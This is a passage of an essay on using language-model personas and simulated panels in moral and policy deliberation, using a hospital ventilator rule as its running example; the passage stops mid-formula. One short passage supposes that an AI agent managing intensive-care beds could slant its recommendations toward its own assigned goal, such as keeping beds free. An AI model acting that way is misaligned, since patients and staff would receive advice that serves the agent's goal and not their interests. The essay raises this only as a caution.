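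These results conflict with Freivogel's less than they seem to. His agents started from random positions, so they had a lot of room to become more alike, whereas agents who start with the same rule can only stay together or move apart. His agents could also compare all the possible theories at once, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's were bound by their earlier decisions. In both models, separate agents seldom ended with identical views unless the researchers gave them a lot in common.

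Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that if real communities reach a shared equilibrium, interaction between people probably helps. In a court that follows precedent, for example, one judge's decision constrains the next. In the introduction to a collection of papers, *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in which agents announce their verdicts and take account of one another's. The more the agents communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle.

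### Agreeing on one thing for different reasons

Citizens can reach full reflective equilibrium without agreeing on everything, so it may be easier to achieve than a shared equilibrium. Lohse used a version of the model by Beisbart and colleagues to study when it is likely. Each simulated society had four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. The doctrines implied or contradicted the everyday judgments at random. A doctrine could also imply the political conception, contradict it or have no bearing on it. (Lohse included two other kinds of connection that seem unlikely in practice.)

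Lohse covered all 70 possible combinations of connections between the doctrines and the political conception. For each combination, he generated 100 random societies, each with ten sets of starting commitments, for a total of 70,000 runs. The agents changed only one sentence at a time, because no real citizen could compare every possible position.

Across all runs, agents accepted the political conception 35% of the time. They accepted it 74.5% of the time when all four doctrines implied it, and never when all four contradicted it or when none had any bearing on it. This supports Rawls's assumption that citizens need doctrines that positively support the conception, not just doctrines that leave room for it.

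However, the simulation's design makes the result for neutral doctrines almost inevitable. None of the starting commitments concerned politics, so an agent had no reason to accept the political conception unless a doctrine led to it. Real citizens have political convictions, such as the belief that the state shouldn't jail people without trial, and a conception that explains those convictions might appeal to them whatever their religion says. Lohse suggests adding such convictions to the model, along with rival political conceptions, which would probably make agreement harder.

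An acceptance rate of 74.5% also doesn't mean that a consensus is 74.5% likely. If ten citizens each accepted the conception independently with that probability, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time, although at least six would accept it about 92% of the time. How likely citizens are to reach full reflective equilibrium therefore depends a good deal on whether it requires all of them to accept the conception or only most.

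### Simulated voices in place of the agents

What follows applies these models to panels of simulated voices, which is an inference, because none of the simulations tested language models.

Faithfulness is the hardest part to carry over. It measures how far an agent has moved from her starting commitments. Beisbart and colleagues mention that this might matter because those commitments may have some credibility of their own, and because an agent who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject. A real nurse's commitments can have such credibility because they come from her work and her life. A simulated nurse's starting commitments come from whoever wrote the prompt, and the model's training fills in the rest. A voice that stays faithful to them is staying faithful to a description, which the prompt writer could change by deleting one line. That would give the voice a different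 starting point, and perhaps a different equilibrium.

The weights also have to belong to someone. Beisbart and colleagues consider that the method might require particular weights, that the right weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might set their own. They don't choose between these, but other accounts of the method give the individual a large role. Knight argues that the individual should decide whether to reject a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that even the most elegant theory has no effect on an equilibrium until the person deliberating is persuaded by it. So a committee member should give up her view about diverting the trolley only if she finds the simpler theory worth the loss.

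Freivogel chose his main weights because they often led to strict equilibria. That is a sensible way to test the method, but it isn't a reason for anyone to abandon a moral conviction. Simulated voices have no explicit weights, and how readily they give up a judgment for a tidier principle depends on their training and instructions. In the Korean policy debates, for example, a one-line reminder of each persona's starting position prevented most changes of side, much as a heavier weight on faithfulness would.

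Pooling the panel's views and looking for an equilibrium of the whole doesn't avoid the problem, because the formal model can't start from the pooled views. It allows an agent's commitments to conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but not to include both a sentence and its negation. The combined commitments of the nurse and the Catholic bioethicist would include both "the hospital may reallocate ventilators" and "the hospital may not reallocate ventilators". Someone would have to remove one of them first, and that person would be doing the single judge's job. Voting could remove one automatically, but majorities on related questions can contradict one another. In Zohny's debates, a language model wrote the final summary, so if it resolved any conflicts between the personas, its own unstated weights decided how.

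If the voices converge by themselves, their agreement may show little. Some models give way very easily, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did to GPT-4.1 in the Reddit debates. In the formal model's terms, such a voice puts almost no weight on faithfulness. If that weight is zero in the trolley example, any single principle scores a perfect 1 when the agent accepts it and everything it implies, including both $s_4$ and the principle that the judge may frame an innocent person. Agreement among six such voices would therefore show only that a principle is coherent, which we could check without them.

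Agreement among the voices would be more informative if they started with very different views, changed their minds only for good reasons, and converged more often than when they wrote alone. Even then, voices from one model might still converge because they share its biases.

Lohse reads reflective equilibrium as a test, which someone's beliefs pass if they could have resulted from the process, even if the person never went through it. This reading offers a more promising use for simulation, because a computer might run the test for a nurse. It would need her starting commitments, the relevant arguments and her own weights, and it could show her which of her convictions conflict and what she would lose by giving up each one. DePaul and Knight would object that she can't know in advance how an argument or experience will change her. Even with the computer's help, she would still be the single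 judge, because the commitments would be hers and she could reject the result.

Personas could also help people look for the kind of agreement Rawls had in mind. In Lohse's simulations, agreement depended on support from the parties' own doctrines. A hospital could ask a Kantian persona and a Catholic persona to derive the same ventilator rule, each from its own principles, and real Kantians and Catholics could check whether the derivations work. If they do, committee members may be able to accept the rule without giving up their deeper views, and the personas wouldn't need to accept it themselves.

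### Accepting more than one equilibrium

Freivogel argues that failure to converge needn't be a defect. He takes his results to support pluralism about justification, the view that people can be justified in holding different positions. On this view, two doctors could both reason well, end in different equilibria, and both be justified. He denies that this means "anything goes", because the method greatly reduces the number of positions. He also recommends always reporting an equilibrium together with the starting commitments, arguments and weights that produced it.

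Learning that others have reached a different equilibrium can be a reason to reconsider your own. The philosopher Folke Tersman, whose argument Brun and colleagues summarise, goes further. He holds that if equally competent people disagree with you about a moral judgment, you can no longer treat it as a considered judgment, so you should leave it out when you look for an equilibrium. People who do this are less likely to end up with radically different views. Tersman admits that having fewer judgments to work from makes ties between theories more common.

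Under his argument, simulated voices have little power, since we have no good evidence that a persona is as competent a moral judge as the person it disagrees with. If personas did count, anyone could make you set aside a conviction by prompting a model to play someone who rejects it. A committee member who hears a simulated bioethicist object should consider the objection, but the disagreement alone gives her no reason to suspend her judgment.

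Pluralism suggests a more modest task for a panel. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, quote the philosopher David Lewis, who said the common task of philosophers is to find out what equilibria there are. A panel could help with this without reaching an equilibrium of its own. It could propose principles, work out what each one implies about particular patients, and list the judgments a person would have to give up to accept it. If the reduction from 870 starting positions to 22 equilibria is typical, the resulting list might be short enough to use, though real moral topics involve far more than seven sentences.

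Each committee member would then have to decide which of the listed positions, if any, she could accept. The hospital still needs one ventilator rule, even if its staff are justified in holding different equilibria. If they have reached something like Rawls's full reflective equilibrium about how to treat patients fairly, they may already agree on a rule, though for different reasons. Otherwise, they will need another way to choose one, and those who lose may still be justified in thinking the choice wrong.

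## Who or what turns the voices into one conclusion?

A hospital has to adopt one ventilator rule even if its staff disagree. If it wants a simulated panel to recommend that rule, it needs a combining rule, a procedure that turns many voices into one conclusion.

The obvious choice is a vote. Nobody then has to decide which voice is right, but somebody still has to choose the options and the personas who vote. In Zohny's debates, the ballot listed four rules, so no persona could vote for the longer trial that the nurse proposed. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could keep the status quo or leave the European Union but couldn't choose anything in between, even if more of them would have supported it. A designer can also more or less settle the result by including three Kantians and one consequentialist.

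### When majorities contradict each other

Voting has a deeper problem when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Suppose three simulated voices consider whether it is wrong to withdraw a ventilator from one patient to save more patients. They agree that it is wrong exactly when two premises are true: withdrawing a ventilator is killing, and killing to save more people is wrong.

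| | Withdrawing a ventilator is killing | Killing to save more is wrong | Withdrawing a ventilator to save more is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice B | Yes | No | No |
| Voice C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voice is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most that the defendant broke it, while only a minority find the defendant liable.

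Majority votes on the premises can conflict even with a unanimous vote on the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each premise wins by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice because each doubts a different premise.

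A better voting system won't fix this. List and Pettit proved that if a procedure accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike and treats all statements alike, its group judgments will sometimes leave a question unanswered, contradict each other or omit something they imply.

The table shows why. If the procedure treats all members alike and all statements alike, only the number of supporters can determine whether the panel accepts a statement. The two premises have two supporters each, and so does the statement that withdrawing a ventilator to save more is *not* wrong. The panel must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and rejecting them commits the panel to saying that withdrawal is wrong, which implies the two premises it rejected.

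Every way out has a drawback. One way is for the members to talk until their views line up. Suppose C comes to reject the second premise too, so A accepts everything, B accepts only the first premise and C accepts nothing. If we put the members in the order A, B, C, those who say yes to any question are all at A's end. The majority then always agrees with B, who is in the middle, so its answers are as consistent as B's. This works for any odd number of members, but only if their views line up. Simulated voices may converge easily, though often for reasons that have little to do with the arguments.

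The panel could also let one person make the final decision, perhaps only when majorities conflict and with a right of appeal, which would openly bring back the single judge.

It could instead vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. The ventilator panel would then conclude that withdrawal is wrong, although two of its three members disagree, and the workers would lose a pay rise that all of them want to keep. Someone must also decide which statements count as premises. B and C might be surer that withdrawal is acceptable than of any general claim about killing. If so, the panel should start from that verdict and give up a premise. Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise premises in light of verdicts as well as the reverse, so a rule that always puts premises first leaves out part of the method.

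A panel can avoid contradictions by requiring more than a simple majority. With $k$ linked questions, it accepts a statement only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of the voices support it, which for three questions means more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the voices then reject each accepted statement, so at least one voice accepts them all. Because that voice is consistent, the accepted statements are too. But in the example no statement has enough support, so the panel reaches no conclusion and the hospital still has no rule. List and Pettit also mention tolerating the contradiction or refusing to draw the conclusion, but they think either would leave a group too irrational to guide its actions.

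More sophisticated statistics can't produce a consensus that doesn't exist. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several models' moral judgments into a collective opinion, then adjusts models that diverge from it. On deontology and utilitarianism, the adjustment made one small model agree less with the collective. According to the paper, this happened because most of the models were too uncertain to form a clear consensus.

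### A parliament of moral theories

Voices that bargain may find a compromise that a simple vote would miss. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 for someone unsure which moral theory is right. That person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

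Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry.

| Moral view | Kira's confidence in it | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, curry |

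Kira orders the pie if she follows the view she finds most likely, and the linguine if she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, although it has only a 30% chance of being permissible. Sixty of every hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but none strongly oppose the curry.

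The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with a small minority, whose favourite might be drawn. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so Kira never has to act on a proposal that nearly all the delegates opposed. Real politicians would realise there was no lottery, but imaginary delegates can be assumed to believe in it.

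The parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the outcome depends on which pair the delegates vote on. Considering many decisions together makes this less of a problem, because delegates can concede on matters they care little about. But the problem disappears only if the parliament considers every decision of a lifetime at once, which nobody could do in practice. Newberry and Ord also admit that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

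Kira is the judge here, because the seats reflect her confidence in each theory. The method has no rule for dividing seats when several people have different levels of confidence. The members of a hospital committee would have to agree on how likely Kantianism is to be true before they could use such a parliament.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an automated version in which language models act as the delegates. Each delegate drafts an answer for its own theory, revises the other delegates' answers in turn and scores the final versions from 0 to 1. If $w_j$ is the weight of theory $j$ and $s_j(A)$ is its delegate's score for answer $A$, the winner is the answer with the highest total:

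$$S(A)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(A).$$

They describe the component that picks the winner as "a very basic Judge", but whoever sets the weights has more influence over the result. Suppose a utilitarian delegate scores reallocating ventilators at 1 and never reallocating them at 0.4, while a deontologist scores them at 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, never reallocating wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the designer gives utilitarianism 60% of the weight, reallocating wins by 0.68 to 0.60. Adding the scores also assumes that a deontologist's 0.9 means the same as a utilitarian's 0.9. Newberry and Ord designed their parliament partly to avoid such comparisons.

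So far Ouwerx and colleagues have tested only the scoring. They showed three chatbots 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had chosen for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and then had the chatbots score 20 more answers. These chatbots' errors were 57% smaller, on average, than those of chatbots that saw no examples and gave each answer one score for all three theories. That comparison favors the parliament, since one score can't match three different ones. But the best possible single score for each answer would have had a total squared error of about 2.8 on the published data, lower than the parliament's 3.0 to 3.8. The test is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots could tell the theories apart.

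### Leaving it to a summary

A designer can skip the vote and have a model read all the speeches and write the conclusion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from real people, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own view and rated a model's summary, including how well it represented that view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to assess summaries by 18 language models.

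The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions, and the order of the opinions also biased them. The result for the 18 models depends on the small rating model, whose scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48. General-purpose models were worse raters, with correlations that never exceeded 0.4. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a second chatbot to check whether the first had summarised the panel fairly.

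A summariser decides which views are central and which are exceptions. If it leaves out the only objection to withdrawing ventilators, a committee that reads only the summary won't know that anyone objected.

### Several statements with a guarantee

Fish and colleagues' method, generative social choice, produces a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than one statement on behalf of everyone. The statements may contradict one another. The method combines language models' ability to write new statements with mathematical guarantees from voting theory.

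Suppose 100 people have described their views and the slate has room for five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. The slate is unfair if another statement would better represent some group of at least 20 people, meaning that they would all rate it at or above some level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. For example, 20 people might all rate "never take a ventilator from a patient who is still benefiting" at 5 or more out of 6, although none of them rates their assigned statement above 4. A slate with no such group has what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation.

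They proved that a simple procedure achieves this. It searches for the statement whose lowest rating among any group of 20 people is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. The proof assumes that a model can always find the best statement and predict exactly how each person would rate it. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, but when two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time.

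In August 2024, the team applied the method to 100 Americans' views on abortion. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate the statements, and matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when GPT-4o wrote five statements in one go, so most of the success didn't depend on the elaborate procedure.

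The researchers also checked whether a statement from the simpler slate would have served some group better. The largest such group had five people, far short of 20. This is encouraging, but they couldn't check every possible statement, so it doesn't establish that the slate met the guarantee. For important decisions, they suggest letting participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals an unfairly represented group.

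*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the original guarantee, which breaks down when the model makes mistakes, with one that weakens gradually as the mistakes grow. It also limits the slate's total length and divides the space according to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the more popular opinion gets nine-tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would make the opinions look equally common.

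Someone still has to choose the length of the slate, and that choice determines which minorities the guarantee protects. A view that 10% of people hold is guaranteed a place on a slate of ten statements, but not on a slate of five. The guarantee also covers only the participants, so if a hospital fed the procedure 100 simulated nurses, the slate could represent the simulated nurses perfectly and real nurses badly.

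### No combination at all

A slate leaves the choice of ventilator rule open, and perhaps a panel should too. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) that AI should help people to reflect, group their opinions and keep discussions civil without reaching conclusions for them. Online platforms such as Polis already cluster participants' opinions to show where people agree and disagree. A panel could similarly map positions on ventilators, with the reasons for each, and leave the decision to the committee.

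Making such a map still takes judgment. One map might put everyone who opposes withdrawal in a single group, while another separates those who think it betrays the patient from those who fear a lawsuit. A committee using the first map might promise all the opponents legal protection, which would satisfy only those who fear a lawsuit. Enríquez and colleagues warn that models often underrepresent minority views when they condense opinions, so the people who hold those views should get to check the map.

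A committee member could also read the full transcript and make up her own mind. This makes it clear who is judging and lets her weigh reasons that a vote would ignore. But people are prone to what economists call correlation neglect: they treat sources that share an origin as if they were independent, and become too confident. Enríquez and colleagues list this among the obstacles to good deliberation. If 18 of 20 personas oppose withdrawal, a reader may feel that she has heard 18 opinions, even if she knows that one model wrote them all.

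### Neuman's view from everywhere

All these methods begin with separate voices. If a model's default voice were the "view from everywhere" that Neuman considers, training would already have combined humanity's standpoints, and a panel might be unnecessary. He contrasts this view with Rawls's thought experiment, the original position.

In Rawls's original position, people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, race, sex, talents or religion. Rawls expected a fair agreement because nobody would know which principles favoured them. He thought people would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only if they benefited the worst off. Critics reply that someone who sets aside her race may also set aside what she knows about racism. The veil is also psychologically difficult to imagine,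 because a rich person who tries still has a lifetime's experience of being rich.

Rawls sought impartiality by having people reason without knowing who they are. Neuman hypothesizes that a language model might approach it by accumulating descriptions of many identities without having one of its own. A model may really reason as Rawls hoped, ignoring who people are but considering how badly off they are. But Neuman also gives more mundane reasons its answers may sound impartial: compromise among the positions in its training text, the norms of educated institutions, or post-training.

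A recommendation to tax the rich and help the poor would fit all four explanations, so Neuman proposes experiments that change one feature of a dilemma at a time. Researchers would first give a model no identity, then tell it that it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker, and finally tell it that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. If the model reasons impartially, its assigned identity should make little difference.

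One proposed test would use invented peoples, such as the Orins, the Belans and the Taves, and specify each one's size, income, health and opportunities. If the model's decisions change when familiar labels such as "Black" or "Christian" replace the invented names, it is responding to associations with the labels. Another test would reverse a familiar history, so that the formerly dominant group is now poor and the formerly marginalised group controls most of the wealth. A Rawlsian model would protect whichever group is worst off now. Comparing models before and after post-training would help show where any such pattern comes from.

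The wording of the veil needs care. Suppose 90% of a society are Orins and 10% are Belans. One policy gives each Orin 10 units of welfare and each Belan 2, while another gives them 8 and 6. Someone who is equally likely to be any person can expect 9.2 units under the first policy and 7.8 under the second. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil should choose by this average, which makes them utilitarians. Rawls would choose the second policy because its worst-off members have 6 units rather than 2. But if the prompt makes membership of either group equally likely, the expected amounts are 6 and 7, and even a utilitarian chooses the second policy, so an experiment with that prompt couldn't distinguish the two ways of reasoning.

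In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people with models before and after post-training, but the draft contains a research design and no results. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's default voice leaned towards saving people of higher status in self-driving car dilemmas. That is hard to reconcile with indifference to identity, although this is only one older model.

Neuman wants a similar test for personas. The most demanding of his three degrees of likeness, which he calls structural reconstruction, requires a voice to reproduce how a group's members weigh conflicting values and disagree among themselves. He recommends testing for it with people whose identities suggest conflicting views, such as poor conservatives or religious progressives, because no single stereotype predicts their answers. The models that Shor and colleagues tested did badly on one such group,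 Black Republicans.

Even a model that passed these tests might not stay impartial. Neuman points out that a chatbot has no stake in which policy is chosen, but an AI agent with lasting goals and a role in an organisation might have one. If a hospital used such an agent to manage its intensive-care beds, the agent's recommendations about ventilators could favour a goal the hospital had given it, such as keeping beds free.

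### How much should each view count?

Neuman concedes that the text a model learns from is "not a democratic sample of human experience". Affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more of it, English has a privileged place, and outsiders write much of what it contains about marginalised groups. Sentences also differ in influence, depending on how often they are repeated, how predictable they are and when they appear in training. A minority view with a long and eloquent literature may shape a model more than a common intuition that few people have written down.

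Developers could add text from neglected traditions, and panel designers could add seats, but both would then have to decide how much each view should count. Suppose a hospital asks three groups whether it may reallocate ventilators, and 80% of intensive-care doctors, 60% of nurses and 20% of disabled patients say yes.

| Basis for the weights | Doctors | Nurses | Disabled patients | Overall support |
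|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of people | 20% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Expertise | 60% | 30% | 10% | 68% |
| Vulnerability | 10% | 20% | 70% | 34% |
| Equal weight for each group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 53% |

Opinions are the same in every row, but the policy fails if the hospital gives the most weight to the people with the most to lose. There is a reason for each basis, since counting people respects their equality, doctors know more about survival, and disabled patients might die if the rule is wrong. Neuman adds past exclusion as another basis and asks whether a hateful position should count at all. He concludes that there is no neutral answer and that "reweighting a model is itself an act of political philosophy".

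Careless pooling can reverse a preference that everyone shares. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The paper interprets this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

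Suppose doctors rate one ventilator rule at 6 and another at 5, while nurses rate them at 3 and 2. Both professions prefer the first rule. But if nurses supply 90% of the ratings for the first rule and doctors supply 90% of those for the second, the second rule gets the higher average, 4.7 to 3.3. A designer can prevent this reversal by having every persona rate every option.

These precautions won't settle whether a disabled patient's view should count for more than a doctor's. Neuman thinks the people affected should be able to correct how the model represents them and contest the weights. A hospital could make that easier by publishing its weights before the panel meets and reporting what the panel would have recommended under the main alternative weightings.

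## Can simulated voices stand in for people who were not asked?

A hospital that writes a ventilator rule can't hear from everyone the rule will affect. Some nurses will be on shift during the meeting, some patients are unconscious, and most of the people who will one day need a ventilator there don't know it yet. A language model could simulate the missing people, but it's unclear whether it would say what they would have said, and whether an accurate prediction is as good as asking them.

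Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that most disabled patients would oppose a rule, so the hospital drops it. The decision matches what those patients want, but they had no part in making it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's distinction between correspondence, which means that a decision matches your view, and contributory influence, which means that your view helped bring the decision about. Simulations still make large errors about many groups, but even a perfectly accurate one would guarantee only correspondence, not contributory influence.

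### The case for simulating absent people

In a large society, only a few people can discuss any question together at length. As a partial remedy, the political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000) that much of the discussion take place inside each person's head, an idea he developed in his book *Reflective Democracy* (2003). He suggests that people imagine themselves in others' positions and ask what those others would say about a proposal. The better we do this, he argues, the less it matters that millions of people can't all deliberate together. Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, stresses that Goodin doesn't mean this inner discussion to exclude discussion in groups.

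Goodin was writing about human imagination, but simulated voices suit his proposal well. A surgeon who has never cared for a disabled child can imagine only some of what the parent of one would say, and a simulated parent might raise something she hadn't thought of. The realistic alternative to simulation is often guesswork too, and people guess badly. Lafont points to research by Broockman and Skovron on the wide gap between what political officials think their constituents want and what those constituents do want. In the tests by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 guessed groups' survey answers better than people did.

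The case for using simulated voices is strongest when nobody could ask the people concerned. If a patient arrives unconscious, doctors commonly ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, and they act on that prediction because they have nothing better. If a digital twin of the patient predicted more accurately than an exhausted relative, doctors might have reason to consult it too. Researchers could test such twins by building them for patients who are awake and comparing the predictions with the patients' own answers.

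Nobody can ask future generations either, and there is no way to check a simulation of them. Suppose the hospital is thinking of selling its emergency stock of ventilators, which would save money now but could lead to deaths in a pandemic thirty years from now. Its board could fail those later patients by misjudging what they will need or by not caring enough about it. A simulated speech by a patient from 2056 might help the board care, because a person is harder to ignore than a line in a budget. It can't do much to correct the board's misjudgments, since the model has learned only from existing text. So it is safer to use the speech as a reminder of interests that any patient will have, such as being able to breathe, than as a forecast of opinions. The board could also act as a trustee and try to leave later generations able to make their own decisions.

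### Would a perfect simulation be enough?

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models in research and product development. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, and eight mentioned more diverse data. Six mentioned protecting people from harm, for example in experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal.

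Some of the objections that Agnew and colleagues raise concern the faults of current models. Models invent facts, struggle with minority opinions, and keep the attitudes of the time when developers trained them. They also have no natural equivalent of a participant's reaction time or facial expression. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome all of this. But they argue that substitution also conflicts with three values, which they call understanding, representation and inclusion, and that no improvement in performance could remove the conflict. (*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likewise concludes that models can complement human participants but not replace them.)

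We can test this claim by imagining a simulation that always answers exactly as a particular person would, even as she changes.

Understanding, in their sense, depends on a researcher's ability to imagine herself in a participant's place. They picture an alien that appears in a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, which registers a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't add this to her data, because she has no reason to think it reflects a preference. But if she knew that the alien always pressed the button that a certain human would press, she could use its answers to learn about that human. Most of this objection would therefore not apply to a perfect simulation, provided someone had confirmed its accuracy by comparing it with people.

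Representation means making people's needs and perspectives present in a process, and responding when they change. Agnew and colleagues object that the proposals include no way to correct a model that misrepresents people. A perfect simulation would never misrepresent them, so much of this objection would not apply to it either.

The objection about inclusion, in the sense of sharing power, is much stronger. Human participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. A simulated nurse might accurately write that she would call her union about the ventilator rule, but no union would receive a call. She might also write that she refuses to let a model speak for her and wants the committee to ask her in person, in which case a committee that believed its simulation was perfect would have to stop using it.

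People also change their minds when they deliberate, but simulating the deliberation doesn't change the real person's mind. Suppose the simulated nurse opposes the rule for taking ventilators from patients, then accepts it after a doctor explains how rarely patients recover after a certain point. Suppose also that the prediction is correct, and the same explanation would have persuaded the real nurse. She still opposes the rule because she never heard the explanation, and next week she may have to disconnect a patient because of the rule. The committee knows only that she would have agreed if she had heard the explanation.

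People have a much stronger claim to be heard when a decision binds them or could seriously harm them, as a ventilator rule could, than when a company is choosing between two cereal boxes. The company doesn't owe shoppers a say, so this argument doesn't rule out simulating them, and the only loss is accuracy.

Nobody can take part in every decision that affects them. Lafont argues that citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under and shouldn't have to defer blindly to others' judgment. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that complete consensus is unattainable and that many reasonable ways of taking account of other people's views fall between these extremes. A nurse might reasonably accept a rule that an elected colleague negotiated, because she can question the colleague and vote for someone else next time. She can't do either if a committee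 simulates her without telling her.

It would help if the people being simulated gave their consent and continued to supervise the process. Agnew and colleagues suggest that participants should help set the agenda and then monitor whether their simulated substitutes express their concerns. They add that some people may want to give up the role of participant, but that researchers should find this out by asking them.

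### How much do real people control?

Existing designs leave very different amounts of the work to people.

| Design | Who supplies the views | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Participants write their own opinions and criticisms | The participants |
| Digital representatives | Participants write opinions, and a model writes criticisms for them | Other models |
| Simulated focus group | A model supplies everything | Whoever commissioned the group |

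Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

In a typical session, five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as simulated votes, which it uses only to choose the leading drafts to show the participants. The participants rate and rank those drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner. The system produces new drafts in response, and the participants vote again.

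In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, competed with the machine, and was promised a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so this is a fairly modest result.

The groups that used the machine also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly equivalent to four people in every hundred crossing to the larger side. The score didn't rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the drafted statements seem to have caused the increase. A good human mediator may have the same effect, because views also converged in the rounds that the human mediators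 won.

The participants' criticisms changed the statements. On average, the minority made up 29% of its group. When the team analysed the wording, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a separate experiment with 50 groups, people preferred revisions that took their criticisms into account to revisions the machine wrote without them.

The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who reflected the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

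*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* discusses a weakness of the simulated shortlist. The model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who don't usually write in standard English. A draft they would have liked might then never reach the real vote, and they would have no way of knowing. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who write privately to a machine may miss the chance to get to know one another.

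In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to do one of the participants' tasks, criticizing the draft. Using records of 2,290 people in 1,662 of these discussions, they trained the models to write a particular person's criticism from the question, that person's opinion and the draft. One participant, for example, accepted some form of wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model agreed with the draft and gave the same warning. The smaller one only praised the draft, omitting the person's objection.

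A representative doesn't have to use the person's own words, on their definition, as long as it leads to an equally good outcome. Let $\pi$ be the way the real people behave, and $\tilde\pi$ the way the group behaves when models replace some or all of them. A procedure $\tau$ turns this behaviour into a final statement $\omega$, and $Q(\omega)$ lists how much each participant values that statement. The representatives' failure is then

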